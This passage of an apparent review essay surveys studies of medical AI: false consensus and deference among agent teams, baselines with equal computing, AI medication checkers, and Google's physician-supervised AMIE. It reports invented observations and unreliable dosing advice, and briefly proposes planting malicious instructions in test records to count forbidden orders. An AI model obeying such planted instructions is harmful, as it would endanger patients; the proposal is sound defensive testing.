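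Even so, the trial exposes a weakness in relying on a clinician's final say. Suppose the assistant recommends an INR test for the woman on warfarin in the middle of a long reply, and her doctor writes a plan from memory that omits the test. The doctor made the final decision, as intended, but the woman still does not get tested. A system could list each critical action separately and ask the doctor to accept or decline it. The trial did not test that design, which would also add to the prompts that busy clinicians learn to click through.

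## False agreement among agents, and comparison with a single model

A clinician may treat a unanimous answer from a team of agents as several opinions, but this is justified only if the agents checked the evidence separately before they agreed. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAgentAudit to find out how often they do. It looks for faults in the agents' discussion as well as in their final answer.

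### How MedAgentAudit works

The audit covered six published systems:

- ColaCare and MedAgents have doctor agents analyse a case, another agent combine their views, and the doctors review the result. They repeat this until everyone agrees or they reach a limit.
- Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC) and ReConcile let general doctor agents debate. A supervisor agent settles the answer in MAC, and a vote weighted by confidence settles it in ReConcile.
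- MDAgents gives easy questions to a single agent and recruits a team only for harder ones.
- HealthcareAgent is the closest to a role-split assistant. One agent drafts an answer, others review it for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors, and a last agent writes the final version.

The cases were multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of six collections. Three collections contain text (exam questions and research abstracts) and three contain pathology or radiology images. Each system went through every collection four times, with a different model running all its agents each time, which makes 14,400 cases in total.

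The list of failures came from 3,600 logs of the agents' discussions. GPT-5.2 labelled the faults in 720 of them, and two clinical experts merged its labels into ten types. Two experts then labelled another 360 logs independently. They agreed well (kappa = 0.76), and the list covered every failure they found.

| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| **Reading the case** | |
| An agent invents an observation | 16.63% |
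| An agent ignores the image or text it needs | 4.59% |
| **Discussion** | |
| The team lacks the specialty the case needs | 22.71% |
| An agent does not use its role's specialist knowledge | 42.73% |
| An agent only repeats initial views | 98.42% |
| Agents leave a factual conflict unresolved | 9.33% |
| **Decision** | |
| The team overrules a correct minority | 5.11% |
| The deciding agent defers to a named role | 28.76% |
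| The deciding agent ignores contradictory reasons | 5.48% |
| The team reverses itself without new information | 18.53% |

The percentages have different denominators. For example, the figure for a missing specialty covers only systems that choose their own specialists, and the figure for reversals comes from just 545 cases.

An automatic auditor running on Gemini-3-Flash produced these rates. It checked each discussion for a given failure at fixed points, without intervening. To test the auditor, Zhu and colleagues had three clinical experts judge each of 200 steps it had flagged and 200 it had not, without seeing its verdicts. By majority, the experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags (24%) and found failures in six of the 200 unflagged steps (3%).

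Two of the best-known rates are less certain than that average suggests. The published agreement scores imply that experts upheld only 13 of 20 flags for invented observations and 12 of 20 for unused specialist knowledge. The experts also disagreed with each other fairly often (a kappa of 0.63 across all ten types). Gemini-3-Flash was also one of the audited models, so some of the work it judged was its own.

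### A unanimous wrong answer

One exam question in the audit describes a baby who was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures, jaundice and an enlarged liver and spleen after starting baby food, and asks which enzyme is missing. The MedAgents system gave three agents the roles of paediatrician, geneticist and neonatologist, all running on Qwen-3, a small model. All three chose the enzyme missing in galactosaemia, a disorder in which the body cannot process a sugar found in milk, because they reasoned that the baby food had introduced lactose.

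A baby with galactosaemia would normally fall ill soon after the first milk feeds, because milk contains lactose. The correct answer was hereditary fructose intolerance, which appears when a baby starts eating food that contains fructose. The agent that combined the opinions noted that all three specialists agreed on galactosaemia and that neonatology gave further support, but it never checked that diagnosis against the timing of the illness. A clinician reading the summary would have seen three specialties in agreement, although one model had made the same mistake three times.

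The auditor classed this as deference to a named role, the failure behind the 28.76% figure. How often it happens depends heavily on the model. On text questions, the rate was about 3% with GPT-5.2 and 34% with Qwen-3. On images, GPT-5.2's rate was higher, at about 23%.

Zhu and colleagues also report that deference grows as the discussion continues, from 35.30% at the first attempt to combine the opinions to 68.75% at the third. However, the first figure comes from 4,802 steps and the last from 96, because most teams agreed early and stopped. The cases that reached a third round were those on which the agents had disagreed, so deference may have been more common in them from the start.

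The highest rate in the table, 98.42% for repeated views, is also the easiest to misread because it includes every case in which any agent merely restated an earlier view at any audited step, and a long discussion gives many opportunities for that. The rate per step was 86.89%. Repetition does not necessarily make the answer wrong. In one case, three agents correctly identified a harmless cyst on the cervix and repeated the diagnosis during review. Teams running on GPT-5.2 answered 92% to 95% of the MedQA exam questions correctly, although nearly all discussions contained repetition.

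The figure does indicate that later turns seldom add a check. One question was whether ultrasound makes it easier to insert a tube into a neck vein, according to a study of 240 patients. The study found a benefit in only 52 of them, so the reference answer was "maybe". Three agents answered "yes" because of those 52, and a reviewing agent repeated their argument without mentioning the other 188. Review can still be useful, as when an agent corrected its answer to a question about inserting breathing tubes in a helicopter after considering that two misplaced tubes in only 30 attempts could not be dismissed.

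The figure for specialist knowledge, 42.73%, means that many agents had a specialist's title but gave a generic answer. An internal medicine agent, asked whether a tumour was bloody, called it "reddish" and "moist" and did not assess bleeding or blood vessels. Identifying such answers is a matter of judgement, as the experts' rejection of 8 of 20 flags suggests. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that an agent labelled a pharmacist has a pharmacist's knowledge.

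Invented observations can do more damage because other agents build on them. One agent mistook the label on a pathology specimen for a surgical clamp. It still chose the right answer, but the agents went on to discuss the picture as if it showed an operation and unanimously chose a wrong answer. The rate was highest, at 36.14%, in one of the radiology collections. A telemedicine service that accepts photographs would need to test for this separately.

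The 5.11% rate for overruled minorities understates the danger when agents disagree, because its denominator includes cases where nobody dissented. The rate was between 17% and 19% at the decision points in the second and third rounds, which a team reaches only if it has not yet agreed. In one such failure, a radiology agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) on a scan, while cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal. The combining agent acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant but followed the majority.

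Trusting the radiologist's title would have given the right answer there, but trusting titles helped produce the wrong one for the baby, so neither rule replaces checking the evidence again.

These rates do not apply directly to a team that separates triage, diagnosis and pharmacy. In most of the audited systems, several agents answered the same question, so they had more chances to repeat each other. But deference could matter more in a role-split team, because only one agent covers each subject. If the pharmacy agent reports no interaction for the woman who takes warfarin, no other agent is assigned to check that answer.

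### Did the discussion improve the answers?

Zhu and colleagues also gave each question to the same model working alone. This gave 144 comparisons between a team and a single model across the 24 combinations of model and question collection. The team scored higher in 57, the same in 17 and lower in 70.

The single models answered 73.7% of the pooled questions correctly. Five of the teams scored between 73.3% and 74.3%, and HealthcareAgent scored 70.2%. MDAgents came close to the single models partly because it sent about four-fifths of the questions to a single agent.

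Some differences were larger for particular models and question sets than in the pooled figures. With Gemini-3-Flash, all six teams beat the single model by three to seven points on MedXpertQA, the hardest set of text questions. With GPT-5.2, all six scored five to ten points below the single model on questions about research abstracts. Each comparison used only 100 questions, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, and some of these differences are probably due to chance.

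Multiple-choice accuracy is also a narrow test of HealthcareAgent, whose reviewers look for emergencies and ethical problems. A warning to seek urgent care gets no credit when only the chosen letter is scored. But the result does not support the idea that adding reviewers makes the answer itself more accurate.

### Computing as a rival explanation

When a team beats a single model, its roles may not be the reason. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Consilium* that a team usually generates more answers than the single model it is compared with, reads more text, uses different prompts and has an extra agent to combine the results. Some teams can also look things up. Any of these differences could improve the answer without specialist roles or discussion.

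A single model can also use the extra computing that a team of agents needs. In self-consistency, one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. In self-refinement, one model criticises and rewrites its own answer. If a team outperforms only a single quick answer, its advantage may come from repetition or revision that one model could have done alone.

Bokov and colleagues tested eight models on 190 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with each model playing every role in a team of specialists. For each case, the model chose up to five specialist roles and wrote a separate opinion in each. It then merged the opinions into a draft, which every role could accept or criticise for up to five rounds, and wrote a final report.

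A judge model graded the work from 0 to 3 on eight criteria. The researchers had adjusted its instructions to make its grades match those of six physicians on other cases. The judge graded the main specialist's reasoning and clinical opinion separately. The table compares the specialist's scores with those of the final report, averaged over all eight models.

| Criterion | Specialist's reasoning | Specialist's opinion | Final report |
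|---|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 1.74 | 2.02 | 2.39 |
| Prioritising problems | 2.62 | 2.31 | 2.83 |
| Use of the data | 2.52 | – | 2.64 |
| Coherent reasoning | 2.52 | 2.46 | 2.82 |
| Differential diagnosis | 2.74 | – | 2.77 |
| Clinical conclusion | – | 1.27 | 1.38 |
| Management | 2.71 | – | 2.74 |
| Safety | 1.90 | 2.02 | 2.13 |

The final report did better on every criterion. Facts and reasoning improved clearly, but the differential diagnosis and management plan, which would matter most to the patient, hardly changed. The clinical conclusion, which includes agreement with the published diagnosis, rose only slightly and stayed the weakest item. The judge also graded this item least reliably, with scores that differed from the physicians' by an average of 1.67 points on a three-point range in the cases used to check the judge.

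Bokov and colleagues credit the improvement to the whole process of merging, reviewing and rewriting, and say that their design cannot isolate the effect of discussion. The final report drew on nearly five opinions on average, while the comparison used one. A complete run used about 133,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per case. Nobody tested a single model with that much computing, or merged the opinions without discussion, so either might have produced the same gain.

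The discussion data suggest that agreement is a poor sign of quality. All the roles accepted the draft at the first review in 39.6% of runs, and they eventually agreed in 97.8%. Reports that needed one round scored 2.53 on average, while those that needed two scored 2.42 and those that needed more scored 2.44. The models differed greatly in how readily they agreed, so these averages don't show that discussion made the reports worse. GPT-5.6-Sol usually accepted its draft at the first review and wrote the best reports. Qwen3-235B was nearly as quick to accept its free-form drafts, approving 75% of them unanimously at the first review, but its reports ranked sixth of eight. Qwen3.5-27B never accepted a draft at the first review, and its reports scored higher than Qwen3-235B's.

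### How the choice of baseline changes the result

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares teams of agents with several versions of a single model and with older, specialised software. Most of the tests ran on DeepSeek-V3, which is now an old model. The percentages below show accuracy, except those for written answers, which are scores from a judge model.

| | One model, simple prompt | One model, best prompt | Best team | Best specialised model |
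|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 77.5 | 89.9 | 85.3 | 36.6 |
| Research abstracts, multiple choice | 80.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 | 70.4 |
| Research abstracts, written answers | 91.2 | 91.2 | 81.7 | – |
| Pathology images | 66.9 | 74.5 | 75.9 | 91.4 |
| Radiology images, multiple choice | 67.5 | 69.6 | 77.1 | 89.1 |

On the exam questions, the best team beat the simply prompted model by almost eight points, but the same model beat the team when it reasoned step by step several times and took the most common answer. A developer who ran only the first comparison would miss this and conclude that the team worked. On radiology images, the team had a real lead over a single model, but both were far behind software trained for that task.

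Results were similar for predicting which hospital patients would die. The measure was the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 76.9%, and the ColaCare team of agents built on it scored 82.9%. GPT-4o alone scored 86.0%, and a specialised model trained on patient records scored 94.3%. A hospital that compared ColaCare only with DeepSeek-V3 would have missed two methods that scored higher.

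Teams looked most useful in data analysis, which involved extracting records, building a prediction model and writing a report. On one set of 12 modelling tasks, the single model completed one correctly and returned nothing for six. A team called OpenManus completed five correctly and returned nothing for one. However, the single model only wrote code, whereas the teams were designed to run code and use other tools. Running a program and fixing its errors may explain the gain better than dividing the work among agents, but Zhu and colleagues did not test a single agent with the same tools.

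### A comparison with equal budgets

The clearest test of how the amount of computing affects the comparison uses general-knowledge questions, not medical ones. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each team had to divide the limit among its members. Each question required combining several facts.

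They expected the single agent to do at least as well because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that agents write from *C* and pass on. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. An ideal reader of the full record would therefore never do worse than an ideal reader of the summary.

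The theorem does not settle the comparison for real agents, because they may overlook something in a long record that they would find in a short one. It also assumes that the messages are based only on what the single agent could read. If a pharmacy agent asks the patient a new question or consults a drug database, its message can contain information that was not in *C*. A fair comparison would then use a single agent that can ask the same question and search the same database.

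The next table gives accuracy averaged over two question sets and four models. In the chain, agents work on successive steps and pass on their results, much like triage, diagnosis and pharmacy. The role team has two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic, which work in parallel.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain | Role team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
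| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The teams outscored the single agent only when the token limit was too low for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens the single agent was ahead of all the teams. At 10,000 the role team and the debate had caught up, but the chain had not. The agents did not have to use all the tokens they were allowed. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000, the chain wrote about twice as much as the single agent and still scored lower.

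In that test, the single agent and the chain often failed on the same questions. Of 1,175 questions, both got 265 right and both got 714 wrong. Only the single agent was right on 124, and only the chain was right on 72. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed on about 560. In 23 of the chain's failures, the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer, a kind of loss that handoffs can cause.

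Tran and Kiela also tested whether a team does better when the text the agents read is damaged. When they replaced 70% of the text with random words, the chain did clearly better than the single agent. When they deleted parts of the text or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent mostly kept its lead. A patient's record is more likely to be incomplete or padded than scrambled, so the random-word result gives only limited support for a clinical chain. The questions were also unlike a consultation, in which missing an emergency is much worse than getting a fact wrong.

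### Reasons to separate roles without an accuracy gain

A developer can accept all these results and still prefer separate agents because they limit access and leave a record for auditors. Tran and Kiela left tools and safety constraints out of their study, so their results do not count against this argument.

It seems to me the better argument for role-splitting, but it justifies less than developers often build.

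The software that grants permissions enforces access limits, and it would also stop a single model from placing an order. Neither access limits nor logs require agents to debate or have specialist titles. Logs are also limited as evidence. Bokov and colleagues note that a model's written explanation can rationalise a decision it reached for other reasons.

A hospital could easily test this claim by planting malicious instructions in a thousand test records and counting how many forbidden orders each design places. It could also time how long investigators take to find the cause of a known error. If the multi-agent design does better on these measures and no worse at diagnosing patients and judging urgency, its extra cost may be worthwhile.

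### What a fair comparison would hold constant

To measure the effect of the roles, researchers would have to give every design the same underlying model, patient information, clinical rules and tools. They would also have to match the total computing, including the tokens used by the orchestrator and by any agent that combines answers, and allow the same number of final diagnoses. Microsoft's diagnostic panel, for one, never faced a single model with an equal budget. Four designs would separate the main explanations:

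- One model answers once, with the instructions for every role in its prompt.
- The same model uses the team's full budget to answer repeatedly or revise its work. Any gain over a single answer comes from computing.
- Several agents without specialist roles share that budget and discuss the case. Any further gain comes from having them interact.
- The role-split team does the same with its specialist roles. Only a gain over the agents without roles is evidence for the roles themselves.

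Mixing models from different providers should be tested separately, since it could help whether or not the agents have separate roles. Scoring should count under-triage, omissions and false alarms as well as correct diagnoses.

Such a test needs more cases than most of these studies used. Suppose that in 15% of cases either the team or the single model is right and the other is wrong, close to the 17% in Tran and Kiela's test, and that the team is truly three percentage points more accurate. Researchers would need about 1,300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

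## The pharmacy role: medication checking in Singapore

Medicines were the most common weakness in the TeleMedBench consultations, so pharmacy is an obvious role for a separate agent. Researchers in Singapore tested a language model in this role, first alone and then as an aid to pharmacists. Pharmacists found more errors with the model's help, but they still missed about a third of the most dangerous ones.

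### What a medication check involves

The checker first has to establish which drug the prescriber ordered, at what dose and by what route. *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the Singapore study, and its test cases include errors of all three kinds. One patient needed cinacalcet for a gland disorder, but the prescriber ordered cinnarizine, which treats vertigo. Another patient's thyroid hormone was ordered in milligrams instead of micrograms, a thousandfold overdose. A third patient's steroid drops were ordered for the wrong eye.

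The checker then compares the order with the patient. The pregnancy example below comes from *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from the early Singapore cases.

| Check | Example | What the checker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Sildenafil with isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug | Every other medicine the patient takes |
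| Allergies | Co-amoxiclav for a patient who gets a rash from amoxicillin | The allergy and the reaction |
| Kidney function | An unadjusted dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, in kidney failure | A recent blood test and the patient's weight |
| Pregnancy | The contraceptive pill for a woman with a pregnancy on her record | Whether she is still pregnant |
| Duplicated treatment | Simvastatin and atorvastatin together | The class of every medicine on the list |
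| Omissions | No antibiotic for a patient with suspected sepsis | The diagnosis |

### What a database can settle

Some of these answers are the same for every patient. Co-amoxiclav always contains amoxicillin, and simvastatin and atorvastatin are both statins. A database gives the right answer every time, but a language model without one may not. The model that Normand and colleagues tested had no database, and it misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, in three different ways, including once as an opioid.

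Other answers depend on the patient. One woman had prescriptions for ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, which a simple rule against duplicates would flag. The model also flagged them and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, although its instructions included a warning that doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. Even well-established rules need interpretation. A clinician reviewed 73 patients flagged by eight standard prescribing rules and agreed in 51 cases (70%) that the flagged problem needed action.

 

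*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) introduces PharmGraph-Auditor, a prescription checker that keeps drug facts and limits in a knowledge base. A language model reasons from them instead of from memory.

A database would have prevented only a small share of the failures in the NHS study, however. Normand and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the coded records of 277 adults in north-west England. It raised a concern about all 206 patients who had a problem, and about 12 of the 71 who had none. But it identified every problem and proposed the right action (or correctly proposed none) for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Of the 178 failures the researchers counted, 25 were factual errors. In the other 153, the model misjudged the patient's situation or how care works in practice. For example, it recommended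 that a frail 80-year-old restart every heart drug she had stopped nine months earlier.

The true results may be somewhat worse, because the single clinician who marked the answers could see the model's output while deciding. On the other hand, the instructions pushed the model towards decisive action, and it could not request more information.

### An antibiotic for a patient on warfarin

Suppose a clinician examines the 74-year-old woman with the cough and finds pneumonia. Her record mentions a penicillin allergy, so the diagnosis agent proposes clarithromycin. A pharmacy agent that received only the diagnosis, drug and dose would probably approve it, because the drug suits the diagnosis. If the agent also received a medication list that included warfarin, an ordinary interaction database would be enough to flag the combination.

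The alarm doesn't settle what to do, because refusing all antibiotics would leave the pneumonia untreated. The woman could take a different antibiotic, or she could take clarithromycin with early INR tests. To advise on this, the agent would need:

- her latest INR and its date, since a high reading leaves less room for a further rise;
- what happened when she took penicillin, because an upset stomach is not an allergy;
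- her kidney function, which affects the dose;
- whether anyone can test her blood in the next few days.

One rule in the NHS study flagged patients taking warfarin with an antibiotic. The clinician agreed that the combination needed action in seven of ten cases, so a system that blocked every such prescription would sometimes be wrong.

Both the database and the model fail if the medication list omits warfarin, which can happen even when the record looks complete. A specialist clinic may manage the warfarin, and Normand and colleagues found that their model did not account for medicines managed outside primary care records. If the woman mentions a tablet for her heartbeat that requires regular blood tests, however, a language model may suspect warfarin, whereas a database needs the drug's name.

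Someone still has to ask the patient what other medicines she takes. Existing benchmarks do not specifically test whether medication agents notice missing safety information and ask for it, according to *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026). As a simple safeguard, developers could have the handoff form distinguish "takes no other medicines" from "nobody has asked", and prevent the pharmacy agent from approving a drug when nobody has asked.

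### The Singapore study

For the full study in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) placed 91 errors in 40 written cases from 16 specialties. They adapted the errors from hospital pharmacists' reports, so the errors are realistic but may not include the kinds that pharmacists tend to overlook. Each case had a clinical note and a prescription, with a median of 13 medication orders. A panel of experienced pharmacists and doctors judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm, 48 moderate harm, and 14 minor harm or none.

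The researchers first tested five models with and without retrieval, a method that looks up relevant text and adds it to the model's instructions. The software searched a library of the hospital's guidelines and drug reference pages, which the researchers split into sections on side effects, drug class, interactions and dosing. For each question about a drug, such as whether the patient had a reason to take it, the software fetched up to 50 passages similar in meaning to the question. The model answered the questions one at a time and then combined its answers into recommendations.

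Retrieval helped four of the models but not the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 51% of the errors without retrieval and 49% with it. Ong and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages, or conflicts between the passages and what the model had learned in training, may have cancelled out the benefit. They therefore used Claude without retrieval in the main comparison, so the results with pharmacists are not evidence that retrieval helps.

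Six pharmacists, four of them with two to five years' experience, then reviewed one set of cases unaided and a different set with the model's output. They had 90 minutes for each set of seven or eight cases. In the table, recall is the share of planted errors found, and precision is the share of alerts that were correct. The last column is calculated from recall and precision.

| | Recall | Precision | Serious errors found | False alerts per 100 planted errors |
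|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | 52% | about 44% | 42 |
| Model alone | 51% | 35% | 52% | 95 |
| Pharmacist with model | 61% | 57% | 66% | 46 |

The 44% is an estimate from the researchers' statement that the model's help raised detection of serious errors 1.5-fold. The pattern is encouraging because pharmacists with the model found more errors while raising about as many false alerts as before, so they seem to have rejected many of its bad suggestions. But the differences in accuracy between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38), and a study with six pharmacists could easily miss a real effect or exaggerate one.

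However, pharmacists found fewer of the dosing errors with the model (43%) than alone (52%). Ong and colleagues think that the model's general training did not give it reliable, current dosing guidance, and that its mistakes may have misled the pharmacists. A medication agent would therefore need a dependable source of dosing information before anyone could rely much on its assurance that a dose is correct.

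Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so newer models may do better, but dosing errors still occur. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The study found that the tool's answers included a dangerously high dose and misinterpretations of research.

### The price of catching more errors

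Ong and colleagues note that doctors override as many as 95% of alerts from conventional rule-based systems, so the few important ones are easy to miss.

In the early version of their study, GPT-4 with a simple form of retrieval found 35.5% of the planted errors, and 40.7% of its alerts were correct. A more elaborate version, which fetched 20 passages at a time instead of 5, found 42.6% of the errors, but only 31.7% of its alerts were correct. For every 100 planted errors, the second version found about 7 more and raised about 40 more false alerts. The researchers chose the simpler version to work with pharmacists.

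Even when alerts are correct, there can be too many of them. In the NHS study, the model flagged about 46% of patients in a general sample that the standard rules had not flagged. The clinician agreed with 46 of the 51 flags reviewed, but a service that stopped to discuss nearly half its patients' medicines would need many more pharmacists, or some way to rank the concerns by urgency. Normand and colleagues judged that about 92% of the model's failures would cause no harm or only mild harm if someone followed its advice. In the worst failure, the model recommended that a 76-year-old woman with heart failure stop verapamil at once, without finding out that she took it to control her heart rate.

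### A medication agent in a team of five

The Singapore model was used alone or with a pharmacist. In *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead assigned medication checking to one agent in a team. Their system reviews order sets, which are ready-made groups of orders for a situation such as recovery from a knee replacement. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where they work, has 1,496 order sets, too many for staff to keep up to date easily.

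All five agents run on GPT-4o. A critic reviews the order set for outdated or missing items, a search agent finds articles and guidelines, and a retrieval agent picks the most relevant passages. The medication verification agent looks up each drug's class and whether the drug is still on the market. A summariser then writes the list of suggestions. A manager agent coordinates the others and sends each agent's output to all the rest.

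To develop the system, the researchers removed one correct medicine from each of 45 order sets and added one unrelated medicine. The agents suggested restoring 41 of the missing medicines and removing 38 of the unrelated ones. However, the researchers adjusted the agents' instructions using the same order sets, so these scores probably overstate how well the system performs.

Three physicians then rated 96 new suggestions on a five-point scale. They gave 54% at least four points for accuracy, but only 19% for usefulness and 16% for feasibility. None contained invented information. One physician reviewed another 639 suggestions and found 122 useful, again 19%. One useful suggestion was to add apixaban, a blood thinner, to the knee replacement orders. Many of the others were factually correct but did not fit how the hospital worked. Similarly, the model in the NHS study had the relevant knowledge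 but applied it wrongly to the circumstances. The raters also co-wrote the study, and they often disagreed with one another.

The researchers tried to reduce the excess suggestions with a filter based on physicians' earlier ratings. It removed 186 of the 639 suggestions and kept 92% of the useful ones. That raises the useful share from 19% to about 25%, so a reviewer would still reject about three suggestions for each one accepted.

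Liu and colleagues did not measure what the medication verification agent contributed, since they did not run the team without it or compare the team with a single agent. The verification agent's tools return a drug's class and availability, so it could not check a drug against a particular patient's allergies or kidney function. That is reasonable for order sets, which are templates with no patient attached, but a telemedicine service could not use the same agent to protect the woman on warfarin. The pharmacist agent in the emergency department prototype was similarly limited to a vocabulary of drug names.

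### Real prescriptions, but not yet live ones

Few studies have tested AI medication checks in working pharmacies. Normand and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found only one evaluation in a real clinical setting. *AI needs patient-level data to be 'clinically useful'* (Paola, 2026) reports that a newer review still places AI for detecting drug interactions at an "early stage" of readiness for practice. Some recent tests rely on exam material. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared five models on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists.

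Narrower tools are closer to everyday use. Stanford University (2025) describes MEDIC, a model developed with Amazon that turns doctors' prescriptions into clear directions for patients while a pharmacy prepares the medicine. MEDIC does not check whether the doctor chose the right drug, so it does not replace a safety check. *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* (Marshall, 2026) reports on a UK government-funded study that found digital tools significantly reduced errors, especially when several worked together and fitted well into existing systems.

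The 2026 study closest to a live test of a language model was retrospective and used 213 real outpatient prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had two junior pharmacists review the prescriptions with and without Qwen3-14B, a small model running on the hospital's own server. The software used each drug's code to fetch its official package leaflet, rather than searching for text with similar meaning. If it found no match, it prompted the pharmacist to check the drug by hand.

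Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate. The junior pharmacists found 34 of these without the model and 61 with it, and their average time per prescription fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes. The leaflets also cut the number of prescriptions for which the model made a false statement from 42 to 10. Eight of those 10 involved drug interactions.

The model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 acceptable ones. The pharmacists dismissed ten of the false alerts, accepted the other five and wrongly dismissed one correct alert. Because the model missed nothing on the original list, the study could not show whether pharmacists who work twice as fast would notice an error that the model failed to flag.

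The alerts would also be less reliable where errors are rarer. In this sample, 29% of prescriptions had an error and about 80% of alerts were correct. Liu and colleagues calculate that the share of correct alerts would fall to about 53% if 10% of prescriptions had errors, and to 35% if 5% did. Anyone judging the alerts of an automatic renewal service, like those in Utah's pilots, would first need to estimate how many of that service's prescriptions have errors.

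The largest gap concerns drug interactions. The sample contained no clinically significant ones, and the model checked each prescription without the patient's earlier medicines, allergies or kidney results. If the woman's clarithromycin and warfarin had been on separate prescriptions, the model would not have checked them together.

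## Google's AMIE and Amazon's Health AI: clinicians decide on treatment

The medication checkers in Singapore and Shanghai gave their output to pharmacists. Google's AMIE and Amazon's Health AI deal with patients directly, but both leave treatment decisions to clinicians. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system, and its developers have published detailed results, including a study with real patients. Amazon offers Health AI to the American public and has published far less about how well it works.

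In one version of AMIE, a physician approves every case before the patient gets any advice, whereas Health AI answers patients itself and passes selected cases to a clinician.

### Supervised AMIE

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE with three agents, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash:

- The dialogue agent takes the history by text chat. It starts with broad questions, then draws up a differential diagnosis and asks questions that would tell the candidates apart. At the end it summarises what it has learned and asks the patient to correct any mistakes.
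- The guardrail agent screens every reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient, the agent revises it, up to three times.
- The note agent turns the finished conversation into a SOAP note, a standard format that separates what the patient reports, measurements and test results, the assessment, and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.

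A primary care physician then reviews the note and the draft message alongside the full transcript. The physician can edit both, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Including the transcript is a sensible precaution. In one case AMIE left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who received only the note could not have spotted the omission.

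Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 scenarios. Patient actors played each one three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the 40 clinicians in the two comparison groups had to withhold individual advice and write a note for review. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and 19 others rated the results.

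| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reference next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
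| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE scored much higher than the clinicians on several rows of the table, but the task suited it better. Doctors learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and normally tell the patient what they think. These clinicians had no training in working differently or in consulting by typing. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a comparison of how AMIE and clinicians would perform in practice. The table is better evidence that AMIE can take a history for a physician to review.

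AMIE's plans covered fewer than four in ten of the next steps in the reference answers, so the reviewing physician often had steps to add. The comparison groups were people, so the results don't show whether three agents did better than one model with the same instructions would have.

The figures for withheld advice come from a single rater per conversation. Three raters had earlier labelled replies from older AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of them. None of AMIE's replies in the new test was a definite breach. In one borderline case, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs all its authors.

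### What the physicians' review added

Reviewing an AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a complete consultation by text. The saving is somewhat uncertain because Vedadi and colleagues took the consultation time from an earlier study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which used 159 scenarios and different physicians. Those physicians typed to patient actors, which is not how most doctors work, so a comparison with ordinary phone or video appointments might show a smaller saving or none.

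AMIE's notes also took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes, probably because they were longer. Reviewers often shortened them, for example by deleting the justification for the differential diagnosis. In interviews, seven reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding.

Other edits concerned the patient's care. Reviewers added tests, called for more urgent care and removed statements that the conversation did not support. They saw a clinically significant reason to change AMIE's plan in half the cases and to change its message to the patient in 36.7%.

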